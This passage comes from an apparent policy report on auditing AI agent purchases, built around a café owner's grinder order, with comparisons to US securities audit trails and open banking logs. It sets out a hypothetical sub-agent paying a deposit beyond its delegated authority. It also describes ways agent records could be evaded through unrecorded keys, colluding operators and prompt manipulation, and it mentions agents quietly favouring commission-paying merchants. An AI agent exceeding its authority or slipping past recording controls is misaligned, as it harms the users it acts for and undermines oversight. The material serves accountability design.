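Now suppose that the sub-agent, pleased with a price it has found, pays a merchant a £50 deposit to reserve a grinder. The deposit ends up on the café owner's bill, and she complains. The auditor would work through the records as follows:

1. Collect every record labelled "grinder-7f3". One is the merchant's action record for the deposit, which names the sub-agent as the party that acted.
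2. Check the signatures, and compare the delegation chain in the record with the one in the access token.
3. Follow the parent identifier to the delegation record. It allows a price search and 10p for data, so the deposit was outside the sub-agent's authority.
4. Look for an authorisation transition record that widened those limits before the deposit. There isn't one.
5. Compare the delegation with the owner's approval, to make sure that her agent passed on no more authority than it had.

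The evidence points to the sub-agent's operator. It also raises the question of whether the merchant checked the sub-agent's authority, since under the draft, services should check an agent's authority before acting on its request.

A check against the owner's mandate alone would have missed the breach, since £50 is well below £600. The auditor also needs the delegation record, which contains the narrower limit. If that record had allowed the sub-agent to reserve goods, the auditor would instead ask whether the owner's agent had the right to pass on that power.

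The same method helps with the cancelled mandate. If the owner cancelled at 09:30 on the fifth day, an authorisation transition record would show the change from "£600, ends on day 7" to no authority. The auditor could replay such changes in order to establish that the agent had no authority at 15:10. To judge whether the merchant should have known, the auditor would also need a record of when the cancellation reached the merchant.

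### Why the agent shouldn't keep its own record

If the agent is at fault, its operator may not want to keep the evidence. The operator of the café owner's agent, for example, might prefer to lose the record of a cheaper grinder whose seller paid no referral fee. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own logs can be useful, but argue that they can't give an outsider proof that holds up if the operator later denies what happened. They therefore separate the agent from the service that stores and signs its records.

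The agent can also go wrong without its operator knowing, because text that it reads can manipulate its model. To contain this, *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among a planner that proposes an action, a gateway that allows or refuses it, an effector that carries it out, and a recorder that must seal its entry before the action takes lasting effect.

Even so, Rhodes and Kang have to assume that the recorder captures everything. Signatures and hashes can show that nobody changed the entries, but they can't reveal a payment that was never recorded. Rhodes and Kang make the assumption more plausible by giving only the effector the credentials needed to act. If the café owner's agent has no access to a wallet key or card token, it can pay only through the recorded route. But if its operator keeps a spare key elsewhere, the record could pass every check and still omit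 a payment.

The overhead looks modest. In a preliminary prototype on a single machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the time for batches of simultaneous tasks. A standard record of eight events took up about 1.1 kB after compression. Rhodes and Kang did not test a busy system spread across several companies, which could be slower.

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow one company to run both the agent and its recorder, because this is simpler. They warn that the two could then collude, and suggest either an independent recorder or an outside log as protection. The September version adds another option, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it deals with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the operators, but if the merchant's side held a copy of the record, the owner's provider couldn't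 change its own copy without creating a mismatch.

### Attestation and transparency logs

The proposal includes two optional tools for auditors who want to know more about a record than who signed it. Attestation helps them check whether the record is authentic by providing signed evidence of which system produced it and what state that system was in. A transparency log, which is an append-only register, helps them check whether the record existed at a given time in the form they now see.

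The stronger kinds of attestation usually start with protected hardware, which measures the software on the machine, typically by hashing it, and signs the result. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the values expected for an approved version. The weakest kind is a statement that the agent signs about itself. When no better evidence is available, the record can include that fact, which is also useful to an auditor.

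AP2's records do not show what software an agent ran on, and attestation could help fill that gap. If the agent's operator rents its AI model from another company, however, evidence about the operator's server may show which model the server requested but not which one the other company ran. Rhodes and Kang also note that a system with perfect attestation can still take actions that nobody authorised.

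The proposal relies on an IETF standard from June 2026 for its transparency logs. The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, compares registering a statement with visiting a notary. A party submits a signed statement, and the log's operator checks that it meets the log's entry rules, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the log's public key can check the receipt without contacting the log. The operator doesn't need to read the statement, so it can be encrypted.

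The standard's immediate scope is software supply chains, but the design is meant to work elsewhere too, and people are already trying to adapt it. The IETF's page for the working group, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists dozens of related documents, including one that proposes receipts for agent sessions.

Here is how the tools would cope with some possible problems in the grinder purchase:

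| Problem | Attestation | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs an altered recorder that leaves out cheaper offers | Can reveal that the software isn't the approved version | Doesn't help |
| The provider changes "£580" to "£540" after a complaint | Doesn't help if the provider alters only the stored file | Reveals that the file doesn't match the registered record |
| The provider claims to have written a new record months ago | May help if the evidence includes a trusted time | Shows when the provider registered the record |
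| An approved recorder receives false information and registers it at once | Doesn't help | Preserves the false record |
| Nobody makes a record | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

A log stops a company from quietly withdrawing a dishonest statement, which makes it easier to hold the company to account. Birkholz and colleagues state that the log doesn't prevent the company from making one.

### How a hash tree proves that a record is in the log

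A supervisor shouldn't have to download a billion records to check one grinder purchase. Transparency logs avoid this by arranging hashes in a tree.

For a log of eight records, the log's software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then a single hash called the root. A change to any record would change the root. The log's operator signs the root.

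Suppose the grinder order is record 3. Its proof consists of three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. With these, an auditor can rebuild the root:

1. Hash record 3.
2. Combine the result with the hash of record 4 to get the hash for records 3 and 4.
3. Combine this with the hash for records 1 and 2 to get the hash for records 1 to 4.
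4. Combine this with the hash for records 5 to 8 to get the root.
5. Compare the result with the root that the log's operator signed, and check the signature.

If the roots match, record 3 is in the log. If someone has changed £580 to £540, the first hash changes, and so does the root. The auditor never sees the other seven records. Microsoft describes essentially the same check for its signing transparency service.

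A proof for a log of eight records needs three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Thirty doublings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log of a billion records needs at most 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is at most 960 bytes.

The proof doesn't show that the provider registered all its records. Nor does it rule out a dishonest log operator who keeps two trees and shows one to the supervisor and the other to the merchant, though the supervisor and merchant could discover this by comparing roots. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a further safeguard in a system for website certificates, where outside parties add their own signatures to a log after checking that nothing has been removed or changed since they last looked. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records in several logs where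 the risk justifies it, so that auditors don't depend on a single one.

### Signatures that outlast the retention period

A signature on a mandate has to resist forgery for as long as anyone might rely on the mandate, whereas a signature on a web connection has to resist it only briefly. Suppose firms must keep the grinder records for six years and the signature method becomes forgeable in the fourth. In the fifth year, a dishonest provider could forge a mandate dated 2026, with a £700 limit and a signature that appears valid. An owner could also disown a genuine mandate by pointing out that anyone could have forged it.

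This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear from their statement which signatures in agent protocols are at risk, if any. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

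New records could use post-quantum signatures from the start, but they would need some extra storage. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a compact signature today takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a NIST-approved replacement, takes 2,420 bytes. The proof for a log of a billion records, which carries one signature, would grow from about 1 kB to 3.4 kB. Signing all billion records individually would take about 2.4 terabytes of signatures instead of 64 gigabytes.

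Firms need to protect old records before the signatures on them can be forged. The transparency standard lets someone register a signed record again in a different log, and a log can issue a new receipt with a different signature method. A firm could therefore obtain a post-quantum receipt for each old mandate while forgery is still impractical. The new receipt would show that the mandate existed by then, so a forgery made years later could not pass for an original. This protection would also depend on the hash function remaining secure.

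Post-quantum methods can also fail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use, but it is a good reason not to build a record format around a single signature method.

### The evidence envelope

The IETF proposal leaves each record with whoever made it or with an audit service. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, starts from the needs of a regulated financial firm and suggests gathering the evidence for each payment into one structured object, which he calls an "evidence envelope". For the grinder, it would contain:

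- the mandate
- the budget limit, £600
- the merchant's identity
- the version of the provider's purchasing rules that applied
- the merchant's quote of £580
- the payment transaction
- proof of delivery
- the reconciliation record, which matches the payment to the order and the delivery
- the outcome of any escalation, such as a question to the owner

AP2's mandates and receipts would supply about five of these nine items. They don't include the version of the rules, proof of delivery, the reconciliation or the escalation. Gong found no common standard for such evidence and doesn't expect the envelope to be public. The firm should be able to assemble the envelope, and auditors or supervisors should have access to it where the rules require it.

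An envelope would be easier for a supervisor to read than records scattered among five companies. But the firm that assembles it also chooses what goes in, and that firm may be the one under investigation. Linked records would let the supervisor check the envelope against copies held by the merchant and the feed's seller. The firm could combine the two by using the trace identifier to collect the envelope's contents and listing the original records inside it.

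*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a separate Internet-Draft, also includes an "Audit Package" for inspection by outsiders such as regulators.

### Know Your Agent

Banks have to know their customers, and Gong argues that firms should also know the agents that act for those customers or deal with them. His "Know Your Agent" scheme has five parts. For the sub-agent in the grinder purchase, a firm would need to find out the following:

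| Part | What the firm needs to know | For the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person is ultimately behind it | The company that runs the price-search service |
| Capability | What the agent can do, with which model and tools | Search catalogues, buy data and place orders |
| Authority | What the agent may do | Search for prices and spend up to 10p on data |
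| Provenance | What led to a particular action | The agent's instruction, the data the sub-agent bought and the tools it used |
| Recourse | Who can stop the agent or put things right | A named contact and a way to dispute the £50 deposit |

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. The sub-agent could pay a deposit but wasn't authorized to. Its operator may also change its model or tools later, so checking it only when it first appears isn't enough.

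Payment firms have a practical reason to want linked transaction records. Many of today's systems flag a purchase made from a cloud server at three in the morning as suspected fraud, though this is normal for an agent. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots.

The card network Visa is working on a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, which help businesses pay and collect invoices. When an agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent. BILL then completes the payment.

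The other pilot involves Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. A Hyundai Card agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt under a signed mandate and could request currency trades. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and compared each request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a person. The test covered dealings between two agents, and Kinexys plans to try one-to-many dealings later.

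Both pilots focus on identity and authority at the moment of payment. The grinder purchase involves much more, because the agent also chooses the merchant, negotiates the price and relies on a sub-agent from another company. Outside payments, the identity firm Vouched has proposed a more general scheme called MCPI. According to W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026), an April demonstration covered agent identity, delegation credentials and audit trails.

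### When one operator runs thousands of agents

An agent's identity means little if its operator can create another one in seconds. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name. An operator could also split a large purchase among many agents so that each stays below the amount that triggers a check.

Suppose a dealer wants to make a grinder look scarce and tells 3,000 agents to reserve one each. Merchants see 3,000 interested buyers. If each agent's record names its operator, a supervisor can see that the same dealer runs all the agents.

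But the provider of the café owner's agent might also have 3,000 agents looking for grinders, each for a different café. If the supervisor grouped records by operator alone, this ordinary demand would look just like the dealer's scheme. The supervisor also needs to know whether the agents act for one principal or many, because it can learn very little about either case from the number of agents alone.

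Individual agent identities still help auditors investigate complaints. Gong points out that one account may contain several agents with different permissions, and one agent may work for several principals. An auditor who knows only the operator can't tell which agent paid the £50 deposit or whose limits applied.

*Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), another Internet-Draft, aims to link an agent's actions to a responsible human without using global identifiers that would allow tracking across different settings. Avoiding them would protect the café owner but make it harder for a supervisor to spot the dealer behind 3,000 reservations, unless someone can connect the separate identifiers when the supervisor has good reason to ask.

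### What linked records can't catch

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened. If the feed's seller keeps no record, the auditor may still have the sub-agent's account and the 2p transfer on the blockchain. The auditor could then notice that the seller's record was missing, but would have no independent evidence of what data the seller sent. If the sub-agent's operator also disclosed nothing, the auditor might not know that any record was missing.

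The design also does not protect against collusion among the operators of all the roles. If the agent's provider, the merchant and the audit service agree on a false account, they can sign matching records and register them on time, and a correctly run log would preserve those records unaltered. The main benefit of having several parties keep records is that one honest party could expose the false account with its own record. This benefit shrinks when the same company runs several of the roles.

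The paper also excludes alignment, meaning whether the AI model behind the agent pursues what the user wants. An agent whose model has learned to favour merchants that pay commission can still buy within the owner's limits, and an auditor who checked the purchase against those limits would find nothing wrong.

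## Getting the records to the supervisor: lessons from financial reporting

Linked records help a supervisor only if it can get hold of them. There are four basic ways to arrange this, shown here for the grinder purchase:

- Records on request. The firm that runs the café owner's agent keeps its own records and hands them over when the supervisor asks.
- Central reporting. Agent operators and merchants send standard reports of every transaction to one store, whether or not anyone has complained.
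- Drawing data. The supervisor's software connects to firms' systems or data feeds and collects what it needs.
- Reading a ledger. The parties record their dealings on a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, and the supervisor reads it there.

US securities regulators collect records through requests, central reports and data feeds, so the three methods can be compared in a single market. The evidence on ledgers comes from public blockchains.

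### Records on request

For decades, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to know who had traded a share, it sent a questionnaire on blue paper to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a review of the data that American securities regulators rely on, the questionnaires became electronic in the late 1980s. Regulators still send them, and they are still called blue sheets.

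A firm has ten business days to reply to a blue sheet request. It must give the security, date, price and amount of each trade and, for customers' trades, the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. But blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they leave out orders that the customer changed or cancelled. Regulators need those orders to investigate spoofing, in which a trader places orders and then cancels them to make demand look stronger than it is.

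The dealer who tells 3,000 agents to reserve one grinder each is trying a similar trick. If the dealer lets every reservation lapse, a supervisor who asks only for records of completed purchases will receive none.

Following a chain of firms by request is also slow. Suppose a supervisor of agents gave each firm the same ten business days to reply. The café owner's complaint leads to her agent's operator, whose records name the sub-agent's operator, whose records name the seller of the price feed. The supervisor needs each reply to know which firm to ask next, so the three requests could take 30 business days, or six weeks.

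To narrow down which firms to contact, SEC staff typically start with daily trading summaries from clearing houses, which settle trades between firms. Nobody produces a comparable daily summary of what AI agents bought.

### The crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises derivatives markets, investigated what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the plunge.

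Some of that time went on analysis, and the dates don't show how much went on gathering data. Regulators had several audit trails, each covering part of the market. One dated from 1996 and another from 2000, and both began as conditions of legal settlements. Combining the trails was slow and prone to error, because they used different formats and often shared no field that could link their records. The 2p and £580 payments have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

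The SEC proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, a law firm's briefing, attributes the rule to the crash and quotes the SEC's description of its existing data infrastructure as "outdated and inadequate". The rule required the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, to build a single data store together.

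### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a store of order records for US shares and listed options, run by a subsidiary of FINRA. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes the aim as capturing every order across all markets, from its origin through routing, cancellation, modification or execution.

Reports reach regulators on a fixed timetable:

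| Time after the trading day | What happens |
|---|---|
| One day, 8 a.m. | Exchanges and broker-dealers must have sent their reports |
| One day, noon | The operator tells firms about errors it has found |
| Two days, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw reports |
| Three days, 8 a.m. | Firms must have sent corrections |
| Six days, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the corrected and linked records |

The SEC originally wanted reports in real time. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*, an earlier briefing from the same firm, notes that the final rule instead barred the exchanges from requiring reports before 8 a.m. the next day. A supervisor could easily investigate the grinder purchase after a six-day delay, but six days might be too long if it wanted to stop a faulty model update from spreading among buying agents.

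The CAT links records in what its designers call a daisy chain. Each firm assigns its own identifier to an order. When one broker passes an order to another, both report it, and the store matches the two reports. Once it has linked the whole chain, it gives all the events the same order number.

The Internet-Draft on agent auditing takes the opposite approach. The trace identifier exists from the start, and every party copies it. The CAT's method doesn't require firms to agree on a common label beforehand, but someone has to do an enormous amount of matching afterwards, and a missing report can break the chain. With a trace identifier, most of the matching is a simple search, but this only works if every party passes the identifier on.

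Having both sides report also makes omissions easier to find. If the provider of the café owner's agent left out the £580 order, the merchant's report would have no match. Some trading firms want the SEC to drop what they consider duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges. That might be reasonable in a stock market, since the exchange is regulated and keeps its own records. Dropping such reports would be riskier among agent operators and merchants that nobody has vetted.

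The history of the formats used in the CAT is directly relevant to whether to build records into a protocol. Rule 613 didn't require a uniform format, and the operator accepts several, which it must then use computing power to convert. SEC staff have found that the variety makes the data harder to process and interpret. The SEC is now asking whether firms should report in a common standard such as FIX, the message format that many firms already use to send orders.

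In 2023, two industry groups similarly argued that the CAT could have handled two-sided reporting better if firms had derived their reports from the systems that send messages in FIX, the trading protocol, instead of from "ticket" systems further downstream. This is the opinion of the firms that do the reporting, and nobody has tested the two designs against each other. But these firms know where their errors come from, and they had no obvious reason to favour a protocol for its own sake.

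### Volumes and costs

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in 2016. Several of its expectations turned out to be badly wrong.

| | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025; $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Overlap between the CAT and older systems | At most about two and a half years | Regulators retired one older system in 2021 but were still using blue sheets in 2026 |
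| Customers' names and addresses | In the CAT | No longer in its requirements |

The exchanges declared the CAT fully implemented in July 2024, eight years after the plan's approval and fourteen after the crash.

Much of the extra volume came from machines. In options markets, dealers' software constantly updates their quotes, the prices at which they will trade, and most quotes never lead to a trade. By SEC staff calculations, the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many.

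The number of offers between agents could grow in the same way. A person shopping for a grinder might look at five shops, while an agent could request prices from 500 merchants every hour. A supervisor looking for biased choices can't ignore the rejected offers, so it has to decide how many of them to collect and how carefully to process them.

The CAT's savings came partly from such decisions. The SEC relaxed the processing and storage rules for options dealers' quotes, let the operator move raw data older than 15 days to cheaper storage, and allowed more time for linking. These changes and other savings cut the 2025 budget from $248 million to $188 million by November of that year. A supervisor of agents could similarly keep rejected offers in cheap storage and link them only when it had a reason to examine them.

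The CAT is cheap per record. Its 2026 budget comes to about one dollar per million events at 2024 volumes. A grinder purchase that produced 500 events would cost a twentieth of a cent at that rate. A smaller repository would probably pay more per event because it would spread its fixed costs over fewer events. The one-dollar figure also excludes what firms spend preparing their reports.

The bill was contentious partly because of who controlled the spending. Each exchange has a vote on how to run the CAT, and FINRA has complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the fees. The SEC approved a new arrangement in March 2026, and the American Securities Association, which represents broker-dealers and financial advisers, challenged it in court within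 days. If the companies behind an agent protocol jointly ran its reporting store, they could easily have similar disputes.

### The dispute over personal data

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was meant to let regulators see who was behind each order. A separate database therefore held personal details of people with securities accounts, most of whom were not suspected of wrongdoing.

The American Securities Association has led the opposition to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Its president called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless government surveillance and to foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association has also argued that collecting the data violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

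FINRA came to agree about the personal data. In *CAT should be modified to cease collecting personal information on retail investors*, published in January 2025, its chief executive proposed ending the collection of personal details but insisted that regulators still needed enough anonymised trading data to oversee the market.

The SEC removed the details in stages. In 2020 it stopped requiring social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the US. FINRA's *Eliminating All PII from CAT* pointed out that this still left some personal information in the system and supported a plan to stop all reporting of personal information and delete what the CAT already held. The SEC approved the plan in January 2026.

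The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) gives each customer a number, so regulators can follow one customer across several brokers. Suppose someone trades through brokers A and B. Each broker reports the account under its own code, and the CAT links both codes to one customer number, which the brokers never see. If the combined trading looks suspicious, a regulator can ask A and B who the customer is.

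This keeps names out of the central store and leaves them with firms that need them anyway. A central report could identify the café owner by a code, and the supervisor would ask her agent's operator for her name only if it had a reason to.

The arrangement has two weak points. First, the operator has to generate customer numbers from some information about customers, and the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, has raised concerns about keeping that information. Second, regulators have to send separate manual requests to match names to trades, because blue sheets don't include the brokers' account codes. The Forum also warned that one blue sheet reply could contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

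The industry wants a new request system to replace blue sheets. The Forum suggested that FINRA run it, with replies going to the regulator that asked. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, suggested passing encrypted replies through the CAT. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* also warned that cutting the CAT's budget must not simply shift costs to firms. Removing names from the CAT did shift some work to brokers, who now have to answer more individual requests.

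Security depends on the people with access as well as on the design. The SEC asked the public what controls could stop someone at the SEC or an exchange from using the CAT to target a person out of personal, competitive or political animus. In July, InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (2026) reported that the American Securities Association was citing an internal watchdog's findings about leaked SEC case files to argue against keeping investors' data in the CAT. The leak was not a breach of the CAT, but it is a fair reason to ask how well the SEC would protect the data there.

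### The plan for direct SEC control

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the CAT. Broker-dealers and exchanges would report much the same data as before, but directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would pay for the system. Randall reports that the proposal would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. Since the CAT's whole budget for 2026 is $156 million, earlier reforms probably account for much of that saving.

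Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) counts 29 exchanges and associations that would lose their role in governing the CAT. Nasdaq and Cboe, two of the largest exchange operators, have asked for equal access to the data, which exchanges use to oversee trading on their own markets. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not announced a date for a final rule.

The proposal would also require most clocks that time-stamp trading to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Firms would have to check them before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by up to a second.

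Clocks would matter for agents too. Suppose the café owner's cancellation is stamped 15:09:58 by the operator's clock, and the order is stamped 15:10:00 by the merchant's. If the clocks could be up to five seconds apart, the records don't show which came first. Agent records probably don't need to be accurate to 50 milliseconds, but a supervisor has to know how far apart the clocks could be.

### Drawing data from feeds

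The SEC also collects some data without asking firms for reports. Its MIDAS system collects and processes live feeds of prices and trades that exchanges and other providers already publish or sell.

With this approach, nobody has to prepare a special report, and traders who rely on the feed have a strong interest in its accuracy. But the feeds contain only what exchanges send to traders, which isn't everything a supervisor wants to know. The SEC acknowledges that MIDAS can't follow an order from origin to execution, even when it combines several feeds.

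A supervisor of agents could use merchants' product feeds in much the same way. It could compare grinder prices every day and perhaps notice a rise soon after a model update, but it would not see the café owner's mandate, the sub-agent or the offers her agent rejected.

To see those records, the supervisor's software would need access to agent operators' internal systems. Direct access would be faster than requesting the records and would give operators less opportunity to edit them. But if the supervisor had a standing connection to every operator, anyone who broke into the supervisor's systems might be able to reach all the operators' systems too.

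A middle option would be to automate requests. The SEC has asked whether regulators could query brokers by software and brokers could answer the same way. A supervisor could send the trace identifier "grinder-7f3" to an operator and get the matching records back within minutes. The operator would keep its own data and could log each query as a record of what the supervisor looked at.

### Reading a shared ledger

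The supervisor can read records directly from a public ledger, such as the blockchains that carry x402 payments, soon after the payments happen. It doesn't need anyone to deliver the records, and it doesn't have to trust what the payers report.

Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, has proposed that financial supervisors use ledgers in this way. Under "embedded supervision", supervisors would check firms' compliance by reading a digital-asset market's ledger, so firms would have less data to collect and report.

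Under Auer's proposal, a supervisor can treat a payment as final only when reversing it would cost more than anyone could gain. This condition is needed because the parties that maintain a ledger could in principle rewrite it, for example if someone bribed enough of them. If a provider could avoid a £5 million fine by changing last month's payments, the record is safe only if the change would cost more than £5 million.

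The condition is easier to meet on a large public blockchain than on a private ledger that three merchants run together, because the merchants might be able to rewrite theirs at little cost. A supervisor could protect itself by regularly saving copies of the ledger or by requiring an outside party to help maintain it.

Even a perfectly secure ledger records only what the parties put on it. For the 2p payment, that leaves out the mandate and the goods. The parties could add those details, but on a public blockchain the café owner's competitors could read them. Recording a hash of the details instead would reveal much less.

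### The four methods compared

| | Request | Central reporting | Drawing data | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Blue sheets | The CAT | MIDAS | x402 payments |
| Delay | Ten business days per request | Two days for raw data; six for linked data | As fast as the feed | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Cost | Low until someone asks; then each firm does the work | $156 million budget for 2026, plus firms' own costs | Mostly the authority's | Low for the reader; the parties pay to use the ledger |
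| Data quality | Detailed, but limited to completed trades | Broad, with errors to correct and formats to convert | Good for prices; incomplete for the history of an order | Exact for transfers; little context |
| Security | Data stay with firms, but replies may contain many personal details | One large target | The feeds hold little personal data; connections to internal systems would be riskier | Anyone can read a public ledger |
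| Who could alter the record | The firm, before it replies | The firm, before it reports; the store's operator afterwards | Whoever supplies the feed | The ledger's maintainers, if enough of them collude |

The last row matters most when the supervisor suspects the firm that supplied the record. If the supervisor has to request records, the firm may learn of the investigation before it hands anything over. Under central reporting, the firm has to commit to a version of the record within a day, usually before anyone has complained. A transparency log could offer a similar advantage for records that stay with the firm.

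### Matching the method to the question

Requests suit most individual cases, because the supervisor needs details that would be wasteful to collect for every purchase, such as the wording of the café owner's instructions. The supervisor would need a rule on how long firms keep records, and ideally an automated way to query them.

Requests work less well at the firm level. If a supervisor asks the provider for evidence that its agents favour merchants who pay it commission, the provider chooses what to include. Regular reports from both operators and merchants would let the supervisor find omissions and choose its own sample. It could then request the referral contracts, which purchase records would not contain.

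Some patterns at the firm level also involve several providers. Under US rules, for example, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day has to register with the SEC as a large trader, and brokers have to watch for customers who should have registered. But the Financial Information Forum has pointed out that each broker sees only the trades customers make through it, so a large trader who uses several brokers can go unnoticed. The Forum argued that the SEC could find such traders itself by using the CAT's customer numbers.

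A dealer could spread 3,000 grinder reservations across ten providers in the same way, and each provider would see only 300. A common code for the principal would link the reservations, even if the central store never contained the dealer's name. But someone would have to assign that code and check that the dealer hadn't obtained more than one.

For market-level questions, where the supervisor doesn't yet know what to ask for, central reports or feeds are the only practical methods that cover more than payments. The reports could be short, with common fields such as product, price, time and model version, and could leave out names and full instructions.

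After the 2026 changes, the CAT combines two of these methods. The central store holds linked events identified by codes, and firms hold the names. Agent records could be divided the same way, with a few standard fields going to a central store and everything else staying with operators until a supervisor asks for it. This would make the central store less attractive to thieves and probably much cheaper than one that held full logs. The SEC is still trying to fix its reporting format and request system, which suggests settling both before agent reporting begins.

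### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The CAT has a major advantage that a store for agent records would lack. Only registered broker-dealers and exchanges have to report to it, so the SEC knows who they are, and someone will notice if a broker sends no reports. US securities law also lets the SEC prescribe what records they keep, and exchanges and FINRA can discipline their members.

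An agent operator, by contrast, may be a large company, a two-person start-up or an individual with a rented server. Nobody keeps a full list of operators, so a central store could look complete while missing every operator that never signed up. If an operator had no records in the store, the supervisor could not tell whether it was inactive or unregistered.

Shares are also unusually easy to describe, because each has a standard identifier and one share of a company is the same as the next. By contrast, two merchants may list the same grinder under different names, include a warranty in one price but not the other, or add delivery at checkout. Without agreed product identifiers, a rise in reported prices might only mean that more sellers had started to include delivery in the price.

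Agent transactions can also take a different path from share trades. Most orders for US shares pass through a broker and end at a trading venue, so the broker and the venue are natural places to collect records. But an agent can negotiate with a merchant directly and pay from its own wallet. The sub-agent's 2p payment involves no broker, and perhaps no firm that a financial supervisor oversees.

Payment firms are the closest equivalent to brokers in the grinder purchase. The card network and the bank are identified and regulated, and they handle the £580. A supervisor could start with their records and use them to find operators and merchants, much as the SEC starts with clearing summaries. But these firms wouldn't see the sub-agent's search or the rejected offers, so a reporting system that relied on them alone would cover only the last stages of the purchase.

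## What open banking and account aggregators log, and who can see it

Open banking lets bank customers give another firm's software access to their accounts. It is the closest existing example of software that acts on a customer's authority across firms, and several countries have already had to decide what to log and who may see the logs.

Suppose the café owner consents to a bookkeeping app reading her business account for a year, and her bank checks that the consent really comes from her. Every night, the app requests new transactions from the bank through an application programming interface (API), which is a set of requests that one firm's software can send to another's. Each request is an API call, so one consent leads to at least 365 calls, most of them probably made while she is asleep.

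The industry calls firms like the app's developer "third parties", and some of them can also start payments. In June 2026, the UK's nine largest banks and building societies received 2.81 billion API calls and handled 40.16 million open-banking payments, according to Open Banking Limited, which sets the country's open-banking standards.

The FCA expects agents to build on this system. In a speech titled *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data officer, described Open Finance as the infrastructure layer that will let agentic commerce grow.

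### Britain counts calls

British banks have to report how well their interfaces work. The FCA's *SUP 16 Annex 46BG Notes on completing REP020* (2021) explain the quarterly return, in which a bank gives these figures for each day:

- the percentage of time the interface was up or down
- the average response time in milliseconds
- the share of requests that ended in an error on the bank's side

The definitions are strict, so the FCA can compare banks. An interface counts as down when five consecutive requests get no reply within 30 seconds, and the downtime starts with the first of the five. A night-time outage would not count if only four requests arrived during it.

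Open Banking Limited publishes monthly figures that the nine banking groups submit for their 19 brands. Its *API Performance Stats* show that 2,921.8 million calls succeeded in September 2026 and 0.48%, or about 14 million, failed. Outages are easy to spot in the figures for individual brands. For example, most of Coutts's services were available 96.67% of the time, which equals 24 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

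Availability figures can vary widely with the method of calculation. Bank of Ireland UK's service for looking up a customer's saved payees was available 97.33% of the time by one measure and 85.13% by another that gives more weight to busy services. A supervisor who received only the first figure might not have asked any questions.

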